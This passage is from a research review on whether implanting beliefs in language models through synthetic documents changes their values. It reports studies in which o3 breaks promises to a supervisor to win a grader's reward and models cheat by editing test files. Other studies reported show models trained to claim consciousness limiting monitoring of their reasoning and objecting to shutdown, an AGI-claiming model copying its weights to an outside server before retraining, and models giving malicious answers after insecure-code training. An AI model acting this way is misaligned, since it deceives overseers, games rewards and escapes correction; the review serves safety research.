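Those tests of carry-over covered matters that an implanted fact should affect. A smaller probing experiment also tracked beliefs that should have stayed the same. It used Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and three false facts: incorrect instructions for baking cakes, the discovery of an invented dwarf planet, and the claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are. Each fact had 20 statements that it should make more likely, 20 opposites of those statements and 20 unrelated statements. A truth probe gave each statement a probability of being true, both before and after the models were trained on the synthetic documents.

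| Implanted fact | Statements | 3B before | 3B change | 8B before | 8B change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake baking | The fact itself | 0.27 | +0.53 | 0.09 | +0.38 |
| | Consequences | 0.48 | +0.27 | 0.47 | −0.02 |
| | Opposites of the consequences | 0.40 | −0.06 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Dwarf planet | The fact itself | 0.94 | +0.05 | 0.85 | +0.09 |
| | Consequences | 0.82 | +0.05 | 0.68 | −0.06 |
| | Opposites of the consequences | 0.38 | 0 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
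| Location-dependent mathematics | The fact itself | 0.68 | +0.21 | 0.40 | +0.54 |
| | Consequences | 0.64 | +0.10 | 0.44 | +0.16 |
| | Opposites of the consequences | 0.59 | −0.22 | 0.54 | −0.26 |

In the 3B model, the consequences of all three facts became more probable, but unrelated beliefs changed too. In the 8B model, unrelated beliefs stayed largely the same, but only the mathematics claim clearly spread to its consequences. Comparing the consequences with their opposites cancels any general drift in the probe's readings. For cakes, the planet and mathematics, the consequences gained 0.33, 0.05 and 0.32 on their opposites in the 3B model, and 0.03, −0.03 and 0.42 in the 8B model. The largest gain was for mathematics in the 8B model, which weakens the case that larger models keep their beliefs more separate.

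Before training, the probe gave obviously true statements a probability 0.86 higher than obviously false ones in the 3B model and 0.88 higher in the 8B model. Training on a false fact narrowed this gap by an average of 0.08 in the 3B model and 0.15 in the 8B model. In the 8B model, nearly all of the narrowing came from true statements, whose average probability fell from 0.90 to between 0.70 and 0.83. A similar fall could have hidden a modest rise in the probability given to the false fact's consequences. The falsehood of the fact may not have caused the narrowing, though. Training the 8B model on ordinary dialogues did not change the gap, but training it on mathematical problems narrowed it by 0.13, more than the documents about cakes did.

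The probe also seems unreliable as a measure of belief. In the 3B model, it gave the sentence about the invented planet a probability of 0.94 before any training, so it may have been responding to how plausible the sentence sounded. The probabilities of a statement and its opposite should add up to 1, but the averages for mathematics in the 3B model added up to 1.23.

Each group had only 20 statements, so small changes in the average are weak evidence. If the changes for individual statements had a standard deviation of 0.2, the average would have a margin of error of about 0.09, enough to account for most of the small shifts in the table. Some of the consequences also followed only weakly from the new fact. A sensible reasoner who learned of a new dwarf planet might hardly revise their belief about whether schools had updated their science curricula in 2025, so the 8B model's failure to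 revise it may not have been a mistake.

### Larger and newer models

Results on larger models are mixed. Slocum and colleagues found that synthetic documents worked as well or better as model size increased. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, found severe side effects from a different kind of training in four models with 2 to 31 billion parameters. They trained each model on questions and answers that replaced a true fact with a false one, such as "Lyon is the capital of France". They then retested facts the model had known, up to five links from the replaced fact in a network of 432,562 facts, where two facts are linked if they share a person, place or thing.

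Across the four models, about 36% of answers about known facts became wrong. In one set of runs with Qwen3.5 9B, the error rate was 94% for facts one link away from the changed fact and 75% for facts five links away. A few of these new answers could be correct inferences, since only the real-world answer was scored as correct, but changing the capital of France gives no reason to revise most facts five links away. Similar names explained few of the errors. Answers that also appear in many other facts were the most likely to become wrong, and training the model to preserve a small set of them reduced the average error rate in that set of runs from 80% to 68%.

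Zhang and colleagues describe this as errors spreading through connected knowledge. The weak effect of distance suggests that many of the errors came from general damage. In a further test, 100 simultaneous edits made Qwen3.5 9B wrong on 90% of the known facts that shared no people, places or things with the edits. Gemma 4 31B, given a different set of 100 edits, got only 9% wrong, so the damage depends heavily on the model and the edits. Researchers who change a belief and see a value weaken should therefore report how many unrelated facts the model has lost.

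Putting the evidence in the prompt avoids this damage and can change what current models recommend. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), fabricated evidence changed 29% of GPT-5's suggestions across 800 requests for advice, such as whether to get vaccinated. But a belief stored in the weights may not have the same effect.

Synthetic documents don't always have effects as broad as those Slocum and colleagues found for cakes. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed models' answers to directly related questions, but not their answers to loosely related ones or how they carried out tasks. The tasks may explain the difference, because programming an oven to bake a cake requires choosing a temperature, while many tasks related to farming can be done without a view on factory farms.

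A model can also pass the tests for a deep belief even when the belief doesn't have the effect researchers intended. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on flawed coding tests as compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this belief in related contexts and defended it in debate. Yet when it later learned to cheat, it became more broadly misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Documents that tied cheating to particular ethical stances, a link the model did not already have, did shape what it learned. Jose and Stastny conclude that the method adds new associations more reliably than it overrides old ones.

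The test that would separate the two views requires overriding a belief the model already holds, because any model has read many times that knowledge leads to success. An easier version would use a link that is new to the model. Researchers could invent a training course, implant the belief that it leads to success, and see whether the model comes to value the course. For comparison, they could train an otherwise identical model on documents that describe the course just as warmly but say that it has no effect on success.

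## Whether changing a belief changes the values that rest on it

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports the experiment that comes closest to the separating test. The researchers gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs about what earns a reward, then gave both copies the same choice. In one scenario, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but it could finish its coding task only by using that tool. A version of OpenAI's o3 saved late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

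The edited belief here is a means-end belief, that breaking the promise leads to a good score. Other researchers have edited facts or values instead. If a model learns the fact that employers now hire by lottery, it still has to infer that knowledge no longer helps people get a job, and then lower its rating of knowledge. Editing the means-end belief directly, so that the model no longer believes knowledge helps people get a job, skips the first inference. If each inference succeeded half the time, editing the fact would lower the rating of knowledge in a quarter of cases, and editing the means-end belief would lower it in half. Training a model to call knowledge worthless edits the value itself, which can show which other values change with it but can't show whether the value depended on a belief.

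### Opposite beliefs about what earns approval

Højmark and colleagues implanted the beliefs with synthetic documents. One copy of the model read that the grader rewards finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other read the reverse. Both copies therefore read praise of both behaviours, and only its source differed. This addresses a problem in the simple version of the separating test, where a text arguing that knowledge is useless may also disparage knowledge. The documents described what each authority wanted, not how AI models behave, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

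De Font-Reaulx's formula shows why the swap isolates the means-end belief. Let *g* be the value the model places on the grader's approval, *l* the value it places on the leadership's approval, and *r* the intrinsic value of breaking the promise compared with keeping it. Suppose that doing what an authority wants raises the chance of its approval by *d*. The advantage of breaking the promise is then

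$$A_1 = r + dg - dl, \qquad A_2 = r - dg + dl$$

where *A*₁ is for the copy that believes the grader rewards finishing the task, and *A*₂ is for the other copy. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$A_1 - A_2 = 2d(g - l)$$

Any intrinsic dislike of lying cancels out. If *g* is 10, *l* is 2, *d* is 0.4 and *r* is −3, the advantages are 0.2 and −6.2, so one copy would narrowly favour breaking the promise and the other would strongly favour keeping it. But if the model valued both kinds of approval at 10, the difference would be zero, even though both beliefs affected its choice. A large difference is therefore good evidence of dependence, while a small one is ambiguous.

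| Version of o3 | Promises broken, grader rewards finishing the task (%) | Promises broken, grader rewards honesty (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 | 78 |

Neither version had received safety training. In a second scenario, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. The gap was again small in the early version and large in the late version.

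Comparing the copies with each other was necessary because, in the early version, both sets of documents lowered promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty. A researcher who compared only the first copy with the original model might have concluded that expecting a reward for finishing the task makes a model more honest.

The gap could have grown because the model came to care more about the grader or less about the leadership, and the formula can't distinguish the two. In tests of coding style, Højmark and colleagues implanted beliefs about neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and compared four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and invented European Union laws. Across 14 tests, the average gap grew during training for every pair that included the grader and changed comparatively little for the other pairs.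 This suggests the model came to care more about the grader, since the leadership's gaps with users and the laws should also have shifted if the leadership had merely lost influence.

The value a model places on a means depends on how strongly it believes the means serves an end, multiplied by how much it cares about that end. Changing the belief should therefore have a larger effect on a model that cares more about the end. Højmark and colleagues tested this with two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had rewarded for passing coding tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. The researchers implanted beliefs about two ways of writing lists in Python and measured how far each model sided with the grader against the other authorities. The average gap was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were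 2 and 15. The documents used to implant the beliefs never mentioned cheating, so the models had apparently learned to care more about the grader's approval in general.

This is the best evidence so far that a language model's choices can depend on a means-end belief. The end in this case is approval, which training may have made unusually important, and the experiment doesn't show whether the models want it for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The experiment also measured the models' behavior rather than their stated values, and a model that breaks a promise for a reward might still rate honesty highly if asked.

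The separating test also requires that the model still value the end as much as before, and the evidence on this is less reassuring. Højmark and colleagues trained three further versions of gpt-oss-120b, each to please one authority. Before reading the documents, these models chose what their authority wanted in 67 to 72% of new conflicts. Afterwards they did so in 37 to 46%, which was still about three times as often as they sided with either of the other two authorities. The documents evidently changed more than the intended beliefs. The researchers did not compare the models on a broad range of unrelated tasks before and after the training.

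### Beliefs that appear in answers but not in tasks

In early versions of the experiment, models could state an implanted belief when asked but often did not use it while working. A question about whether the grader prefers single quotation marks uses the same words as the documents, but a request to write a function that filters a list of names uses none of them, so nothing in it prompts the model to recall the belief. Under the definition of belief used here, a claim that a model states only when asked directly is hardly a belief.

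In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) call this the saliency problem and describe several remedies. One is to write documents closer to the test. If the test involves revising TypeScript code, a document about TypeScript rules works better than one about general programming rules. The most effective remedy was to put the test prompts at the start of the training documents, but some models then wrote text that resembled web pages and became much worse as chat assistants.

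For the main experiment, the researchers left out the opening marker and the ordinary web pages that Slocum and colleagues had used to keep implanted facts out of unrelated answers. Leaving them out helps a belief change the values that rest on it, but it may also help the belief change values that don't, which is a problem because the test has to check both.

Even with these changes, when the o3 models mentioned the implanted beliefs in their reasoning, they wrote almost exclusively about the grader's preferences. They could recall the other authorities' preferences when asked. In one transcript that the researchers picked out, the late version recalled that the leadership condemned broken commitments but broke its promise anyway. In most runs, though, the model may not have recalled the leadership's wishes, so part of the gap could reflect differences in recall rather than in values.

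Direct questions can also understate what a model has learned. The version of gpt-oss-120b trained to please OpenAI's leadership was also trained on documents saying that European Union law favoured one style and the leadership another. It answered correctly about the law only 27% of the time, compared with 100% when it was trained on the same documents about the law without the competing ones. In 18% of 312 answers examined more closely, the model recalled both preferences and then gave the leadership's preference to please the leadership. Its values were affecting the beliefs it reported, whereas the experiment was meant to measure how beliefs affect values. Tests of an implanted belief should therefore include questions where a false answer would not please anyone.

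### Facts that need further inferences

Højmark and colleagues first tried giving models documents about a single authority. This version of their experiment failed, but it suggests that a model can connect a new fact to a belief about what would please an authority, and act on that belief. The model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read about an invented European law that required a compact way of writing lists. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and wrote its lists that way.

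The models changed their style by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, which was a problem for the researchers. It is also unclear how much the written reasoning mattered. The documents may simply have made one style prominent, or the models may have partly attributed one authority's preference to another. Swapping between two authorities solved the measurement problem but removed the inference that makes the case interesting.

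*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, also used documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. These topics have more obvious moral weight, but the documents affected only answers to directly related questions. The sentiment of those answers changed, which is closer to a change of value than a new factual answer is, but the model could have picked up that sentiment from critical wording in the documents without inferring anything. A model that has read about overdiagnosis would change its recommendation about a particular scan only if it inferred that finding a harmless abnormality can lead to harmful treatment, that this scan often finds such abnormalities, and that the risk outweighs the benefit.

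The same study also trained models on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views. The training had less effect on questions further from the subjects of the conversations, but it still affected a task that measured gender bias. The study concludes that training on stated preferences influences actions more readily than implanting beliefs as facts does.

That conclusion fits the idea that a change to a value affects behavior through fewer steps than a change to a fact. But the researchers also used conversations to train the political views and documents to train the facts. Conversations may teach a model how to act as an assistant, whatever their content. A fairer comparison would present both facts and political views in both formats. If facts taught through conversation still didn't affect how the model performed tasks, the difference would more likely be due to what the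 researchers edited than to the format.

### Documents that supply a reason

Documents can also change how a model responds to ethical questions without stating what it should value. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents in which concern for animal welfare led to greater efficiency, innovation and sustainability, but which did not instruct the model to care about animals. Midtraining usually comes between pretraining and assistant training, although the model in this comparison was already an assistant.

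The researchers then asked the model 26 questions about subjects such as farming, wildlife and urban planning, and another model judged the answers. The model trained on documents scored 76.8%, compared with 40.4% for one trained on questions with compassionate answers. The documents supplied about 27 times as many relevant tokens, which may largely explain the higher score.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that compassion towards people also rose, compared with a model trained on similarly produced documents about urban density. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The documents about animals did not mention humans, but they often used the phrase "sentient beings", which includes people, so the model may have treated compassion for people as another instance of the same value. Scores for power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, resistance to harmful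 requests and general ability did not change significantly.

The documents appear to have implanted the belief that considering animals produces better results. If the model's concern for animals rests on that belief, it should weaken in cases where cruelty is cheaper and faster. But Brazilek and Tidmarsh designed the documents to create a statistical association between compassion and good outcomes, which could make the model value compassion more without giving it any belief about causes. The documents also described AI assistants as naturally compassionate, so the model may have learned something about its own character. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could train another copy of the model on documents in which compassion and good results appear together just as often, but only because rich organisations can afford both.

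A different experiment kept a preference fixed and changed the reason for it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained a set of preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. The documents for one copy said the reason was that good things should be affordable, while those for the other said it was a preference for American culture. The researchers then trained both copies identically to express the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the copy given the affordability reason preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the copy given the American culture reason endorsed more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

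The documents discussed affordability and America directly, so the model could have learned those values from them alone. Li and colleagues therefore trained other copies of the model on the documents followed by ordinary instructions instead of the cheese preferences. These copies showed the new values less strongly. Learning to express the cheese preference must have strengthened the value that the documents gave as the reason for it, which is difficult to explain if the model stored each preference separately.

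The first copy of the model prefers cream cheese because it is affordable. This preference is one case of a general value, as in Ngo's value systematization, but it also involves a belief about prices. To test whether changing that belief changes the preference, as the network account predicts, researchers could teach this copy that Brie has become the cheapest cheese in every shop. It should then prefer Brie to cream cheese, while its preference for affordable things stays the same. The copy that favours American culture should still prefer cream cheese.

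Li and colleagues also compared reasons with more detailed rules. They trained Qwen models on a document containing five rules and on two longer versions, one that explained the values behind the rules and one that broke them into many subrules. Both longer versions improved the models' behaviour in new situations. Qwen2.5 32B sometimes reinterpreted a safety policy to justify a harmful action. The rate of such reasoning was 20% with the bare rules, 12% with the subrules and 2% with the explanations. Reasons evidently affected how the model applied its rules, but the subrules helped too, as one would expect if the model learns many of its judgments separately.

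### Training that changes the value itself

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) gives a larger example of stated views spreading. After GPT-4.1 was trained on 147 examples drawn from publications of three right-leaning American think tanks, none written by a language model, its answers moved to the right in every category tested. On a scale where lower numbers are further right, its score for the environment and nature fell from 0.63 to 0.49, although much of the training text was about tax. The average fall across categories was only 0.07, and it came from a single training run. The text was also openly political, so a model could learn from it which side the author is on and then give that side's views on everything else.

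Weaker political associations may not have this effect. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), one model learned to prefer sports teams from coastal areas of the US and another learned to prefer southern teams. The first was expected to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Answers to nine questions chosen in advance showed no clear shift of either kind, but they did change. Before training, the model put at least 95% of its probability on a single rating for all but one question. After training, the probability was spread over more ratings, and on some questions the centre of the distribution moved a long way. If any change had counted as evidence, the results would have seemed to show a link between sport and politics.

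The spillover test by Seckin and colleagues also counts as an edit to values, because the conversations changed how much a belief mattered to a character. A related belief rose in importance along with the amplified one, while an unimportant belief stayed low. However, some of the paired beliefs have nearly identical wording, and the comparison leaves out the study's neutral conversations on the same subjects. Talking about retirement for 30 turns might make quiet evenings seem more important even if nobody tries to make the character more extreme.

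Some of the pairs could still support a better test. One character believed that retirement improves the quality of life, and the related belief was that quieter evenings allow for a more peaceful family routine. Quiet evenings are one possible benefit of retirement, so an experimenter could tell the character that retired people in its town have to work night shifts as volunteers. If the character valued retirement partly for the evenings, retirement should become less important to it, but quiet evenings should not. The published averages combine pairs like this with pairs that only restate a belief.

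Ripa and Davies (2026) made much narrower changes in *CounterMoral*. They built 1,200 edits to single moral judgments, 300 for each of four ethical theories. One edit changes what cheating on an exam illustrates from "dishonesty" to "creativity". They applied the edits to GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, using five methods, and tested whether each new judgment held when they reworded the action or the verb. The table shows the average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

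| Method | Original wording | Action reworded | Verb reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| ROME, which rewrites weights associated with the action | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| SERAC, which sends matching prompts to a separate model | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| IKE, which adds examples to the prompt | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

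How far an edit spreads depends partly on the editing method, so it is unreliable evidence of a model's structure. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL appears to hold a separate judgment for each way of describing an action, but after a LoRA edit, the same model applies the new judgment to most descriptions. Ripa and Davies attribute ROME's low score to its reliance on the exact phrase that names the action. SERAC and IKE don't change the original weights, so their results are even weaker evidence of how the model stores its values.

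Judgments about neighbouring actions hardly changed. Under every method, the average change in probability was at most 0.0029 in three of the four ethical theories and at most 0.0074 in utilitarianism. Ripa and Davies acknowledge that this test was limited because it tracked the probabilities of particular words. If a model initially gives "irresponsibility" a probability of 0.001, even a fall to zero is a change of only 0.001.

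Rewording tests whether a judgment is stable, but not whether other judgments depend on it. The dataset could be used to test for this dependence, because it contains broad actions, such as keeping promises, and ten specific cases of each. Ripa and Davies edited and scored the broad and specific actions separately. Editing the judgment of a broad action and then asking about its specific cases would show whether the model treats those cases as instances of the broad action.

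Some of the utilitarian edits also concern means and ends. One replaces the claim that funding wildlife conservation protects biodiversity with the claim that it protects tourism. The new claim is a belief about what conservation achieves, although the dataset presents it as a moral judgment. If a model accepted it, the value it places on conservation should depend more on tourism and less on biodiversity. The benchmark checks only whether the model repeats the new ending.

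### How far the edits reached

The table sorts the main studies by what the researchers edited. The documents about animals appear under means-end beliefs because of their content, though they may have worked by association.

| Edit | Study | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* | Sentiment on directly related questions | Loosely related answers and behaviour on tasks |
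| Means-end beliefs | Højmark and colleagues | Choices about promises, reports and coding style | No broad comparison |
| Means-end beliefs | Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Compassion for animals and people | Scores on four kinds of unrelated test |
| Values | *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* | Political answers and a gender-bias task | Distant answers changed less |
| Values | Seckin and colleagues | A related belief | An unimportant belief, largely |
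| Values | Ripa and Davies | The same judgment in other words | Neighbouring judgments, on a blunt measure |

Four of these five studies found that an edit affected a value or choice beyond the edited statement. Three found that something unrelated stayed stable, but only the study on animals used separate tests of other behaviours. Even in that study, a statistically non-significant result does not rule out a small change. No study edited a belief linking a means to its end and compared how much the same model valued the means, the end and something unrelated before and after the edit. The evidence that edits affect related values is therefore better than the evidence that they affect only those values.

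Edits to facts spread the least, and edits to broad political views spread the most. This order fits the number of inferences each edit requires, but the studies used different models, subjects and kinds of training. It also fits the common-cause account, since a political view identifies a type of speaker much more clearly than a fact about overdiagnosis does.

### Why a failed edit proves little

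If a model's values stay the same after an edit, the simplest explanation may be that the model learned too little. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about its intended traits. The first models could name the traits better than before, but did not reliably show them in conversation. Later versions of the method improved behaviour on most of the safety tests. If the team had stopped at the early models, it could have attributed the failure to a limit of the model rather than to an unfinished method.

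A strong link between a belief and a value can also look weak if the model uses the belief only occasionally. In the worked example, the value of knowledge should fall by 4 points if the model comes to believe that knowledge no longer leads to success. If the model uses this new belief in only one answer out of ten, the average fall will be 0.4 points, which a small study could easily miss. Researchers could look separately at answers where the model's written reasoning mentions the new belief, although a model can also use a belief without mentioning it.

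Later training can also remove an effect, so a test's result can depend on when the test is run. After 2,500 unrelated training examples, the score of Brazilek and Tidmarsh's document-trained model had dropped to 47.9%, compared with 41.7% for the other model. After 5,000, the scores were 52.2% and 51.7%, so the difference had disappeared. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in situations similar to those in the documents. These effects tended to vanish after further training in reasoning, and they did not extend to more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour.

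*Narrow finetuning is different* suggests caution for a more general reason. What a model learns from a narrow set of documents may be more fragile than what it learns from a broad mixture, and may carry over less well to related tasks. A belief that knowledge leads to success might therefore support many values when a model learns it from many books and conversations, even if the same belief supports none when implanted by narrow finetuning.

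Slocum and colleagues found that documents implanted a belief more strongly when they agreed with one another and stated the claim directly. Whether the documents looked realistic or came from a credible source mattered much less. A study of values could therefore repeat the belief plainly in every document, as long as none of them mentions how good or bad the means is. But too much repetition is risky. When Google DeepMind used many examples of a model asking for clarification, the model learned to ask even when the question was "What is 1+1?".

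Putting the belief in the prompt ensures that the model has read it, but this can fail too. When Højmark and colleagues stated the authorities' preferences in the prompt, the o3 models often ignored them unless also told to think about them explicitly. Even with that instruction, the gap did not grow between the early and late versions, whereas it clearly grew with implanted beliefs. The researchers suspect that the prompt made the models think about being tested. Implanted beliefs seem to have avoided this problem so far. In about 80,000 outputs, the researchers found only one in which a model explicitly raised the possibility that the implanted information was a trick.

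A failed edit is more informative if the same edit works on a model known to hold the value as a means. Researchers could train a version of the model to value knowledge only because it leads to success, then give that version and the ordinary model the same documents. Using the earlier figures, the trained version's rating of knowledge should fall from 4 to 0. If it did, the ordinary model's rating stayed at 6, and both models accepted the new belief in tasks as well as answers, then the ordinary model's value probably didn't depend on the belief. If neither rating changed, the documents were probably too weak.

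Højmark and colleagues did much the same with their models trained to please particular authorities. In most tests, the method correctly identified the authority each model served. However, the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader in three of the four coding tests. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the extra training had not fully overcome this. A planted value can be as shallow as a planted belief, so researchers need to confirm both before they use such a model as a control.

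## Whether beliefs or an adopted character carry the change

A belief about the model itself, unlike a belief about graders or laws, also describes the character the model is supposed to be. If the model's values change after it learns such a belief, it may have reasoned from the belief to new conclusions, or it may have adopted a whole character that the belief suggests, as the common-cause account would predict. Two experiments from 2026 produced broad changes of this kind, and the results of each fit both explanations.

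### A model trained to say it is conscious

GPT-4.1 normally denies that it is conscious or has feelings. In *Consciousness Cluster* (2026), Chua, Betley and colleagues trained it on 600 short examples in which it said it is conscious and has emotions, while still calling itself an AI. They then measured 20 preferences that the examples never mentioned, using single questions and longer conversations run by another model.

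The trained model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down. It said it deserved moral consideration and wanted a memory that lasted between conversations. Its attitudes shifted most on self-preservation, autonomy and the privacy of its written reasoning. Its attitudes to having a physical body and to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, did not clearly change.

Some of the model's actions changed too. When a simulated user asked it to contribute to a proposal for analysing models' reasoning, it sometimes added clauses that limited the monitoring. It did this openly, and it acted on its preferences only when the prompt invited it to. It still helped with tasks that it said conflicted with its preferences, and it expressed more empathy towards people.

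Training GPT-4.1 to make an unusual claim about itself was not enough to cause these shifts. A version trained to say that it runs on a toaster behaved much like the original. The researchers also trained one control to say that it is not conscious and another to say that it is a conscious human. The model trained to say it is human behaved somewhat differently from the one trained to say it is a conscious AI, so the shifts don't simply come from imitating a person.

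Readers of the study suggested another explanation, that the effect depended on training GPT-4.1 on sentences it would never have written itself. When one of the researchers repeated the training with answers the model had generated, the shifts became larger. The researcher suspected this was because the new answers were longer and contained more discussion of consciousness.

Two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, shifted in the same directions, but less. Claude Opus 4.0 and 4.1 showed a similar pattern on several preferences without this training, although they say only that they *may* be conscious. The strongest shifts came from using a system prompt to instruct the ordinary GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious.

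### From consciousness to protection

The network account's simple explanation is that the model believes that it is conscious, that conscious beings deserve moral consideration, and that it is wrong to destroy or spy on beings that deserve it. It concludes that shutting it down would be bad. The links between these beliefs are reasons that place the model in a category its moral principles already cover. None of the beliefs is a means-end belief, because consciousness doesn't *cause* shutdown to be bad.

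If *p* is the probability that the model gives to being conscious, then

$$V(\text{shutdown}) = p\,V(\text{shutdown}|\text{conscious}) + (1-p)\,V(\text{shutdown}|\text{not conscious})$$

Suppose the model rates shutting down a conscious AI at −4 and shutting down any other AI at 0. Raising *p*, the probability it assigns to being conscious, from 0 to 0.9 lowers its rating of its own shutdown from 0 to −3.6, even though its principles haven't changed.

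To check whether GPT-4.1 held such principles before the training, one reader asked the ordinary model to imagine an AI that was certainly conscious and to rate 20 outcomes for it from −5 (bad) to 5 (good). The outcomes matched the study's 20 preferences.

| Area | Ratings by the ordinary GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|
| Continuity | Lasting memory (3), ending conversations without notice (−2), shutdown to free up computing power (−4), deletion of its weights (−4), changing its values and persona without its input (−5) |
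| Control | More autonomy (4), more power over decisions (2), improving itself repeatedly (1), less human oversight (−2), always deferring to humans (−3) |
| Scrutiny | Red-teaming (0), reading its internal activity (−1), monitoring its written reasoning (−2), training it on false documents (−3), deceiving it in tests (−4) |
| Standing | Moral consideration (5), caring about humans (4), a physical body (2), negative views of humans (−2), use purely as a tool (−5) |

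These ratings correlated at 0.77 with the trained model's results. The reader concluded that the trained model was still ChatGPT with ChatGPT's preferences, and had only applied its existing views about conscious AIs to itself. The ratings came from one answer to one prompt, so they are only a rough guide. They predict the lack of change on red-teaming well. Monitoring was rated only −2, however, so they don't explain why the privacy of the model's reasoning was among the largest shifts. They also don't explain why the model showed no clear wish for a body.

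One would also expect this correlation if the model were playing a character. A model playing a conscious AI would use the same knowledge of how such an AI ought to feel, whether it learned this from moral philosophy or from novels.

### The case for role-play

Another reader argued that the conscious machine that wants freedom and dislikes surveillance is a familiar character in human writing, and that training a model to say "I am conscious" selects that character along with all its usual opinions. The strong effect of the system prompt seems to support this, since the prompt explicitly asked the model to play a role. But the prompt also keeps the claim of consciousness in the model's context for every answer, which might also strengthen the effect if the model were reasoning from that claim.

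Fiction also contains many conscious machines that hate people. One of the researchers, replying to readers, asked why GPT-4.1 had become a friendly conscious AI rather than a hostile one. We would expect it to be friendly if it kept its old values and changed one belief about itself. The role-play reading needs an extra assumption, such as that the model picks the conscious character most like its existing one.

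*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) gives some evidence that such reports are not role-play. When researchers told models to attend to their own processing, the models reported experiences. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, turning down features related to deception and role-play made these reports much more common, and turning the features up made them rarer. One would expect the opposite if the models were role-playing.

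This doesn't rule out a change of character. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes role-play features as introducing a setting in which the model steps away from its assistant role. Training that changes the assistant's own character might not involve those features. Also, the Llama experiment measured reports of experience, not preferences about shutdown.

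*What Happens When a Model Thinks It Is AGI?* (2026), a follow-up study, tested a claim with less obvious moral consequences. Rivera and Africa trained models on 600 examples to say that they are artificial general intelligence (AGI), and trained a control to say that it is not. They tested each model in 20 conversations where it could use tools. In one scenario, GPT-4.1 found that its developers were about to retrain it and that it could access its own weights. The version trained to claim it was AGI sent the weights to an outside server in both runs, while the control and the original model never did.

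Being highly capable is not usually thought to give anyone a right to protection, so the reasoning that might explain the consciousness results doesn't easily apply here. The idea that the model adopted a character from science fiction applies more easily, and Rivera and Africa concede that the model partly seemed to be role-playing. One reader suspected that the training had taught arrogance and lying instead, since GPT-4.1 might regard the claim as false. The toaster control makes lying a less likely explanation of the consciousness results, because that model also learned to say something untrue about itself.

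The AGI model resisted when retraining threatened its goals, but it showed no clear increase in resistance to a shutdown that involved no such threat. This pattern also fits instrumental reasoning, since a model might behave this way if it treated survival only as a means to its present goals. The evidence is thin because there was only one training run for each claim. In the open models, the gap between the AGI version and the control was close to zero.

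A better test would target the middle step of the argument about consciousness, which is that conscious beings deserve moral consideration. Researchers could take the model that says it is conscious and train it on documents arguing that moral consideration depends on something else, such as being able to take part in a social contract. If the model had reached its preferences through that argument, it should still say that it is conscious but object less to being shut down. If it had adopted a character, it should object as much as before, unless the documents also changed the character.

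One of the researchers suggested reversing the experiment by training a model to value the privacy of its reasoning and seeing whether it then claims to be conscious. The role-play reading predicts that it would, because both traits belong to the same character. If the model instead values privacy because it infers this from a belief that it is conscious, there is no direct reason to expect the claim, although a model might guess that only a conscious being would care about privacy.

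Either experiment would have to train one part of the cluster and leave out the others. In *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) rewarded five small models for expressing feelings, self-awareness and a wish to go on existing. Because they rewarded all three together, their results can't show whether any of these led to another.

### Insecure code and the malicious character

In emergent misalignment, a change spreads widely even though no plausible means-end belief connects its parts. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw and no comment. The model then gave malicious answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. For instance, it said that AIs should enslave humans and suggested a hitman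 to a user who was tired of their husband. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers. For GPT-4.1 trained the same way, the rate was about 50%.

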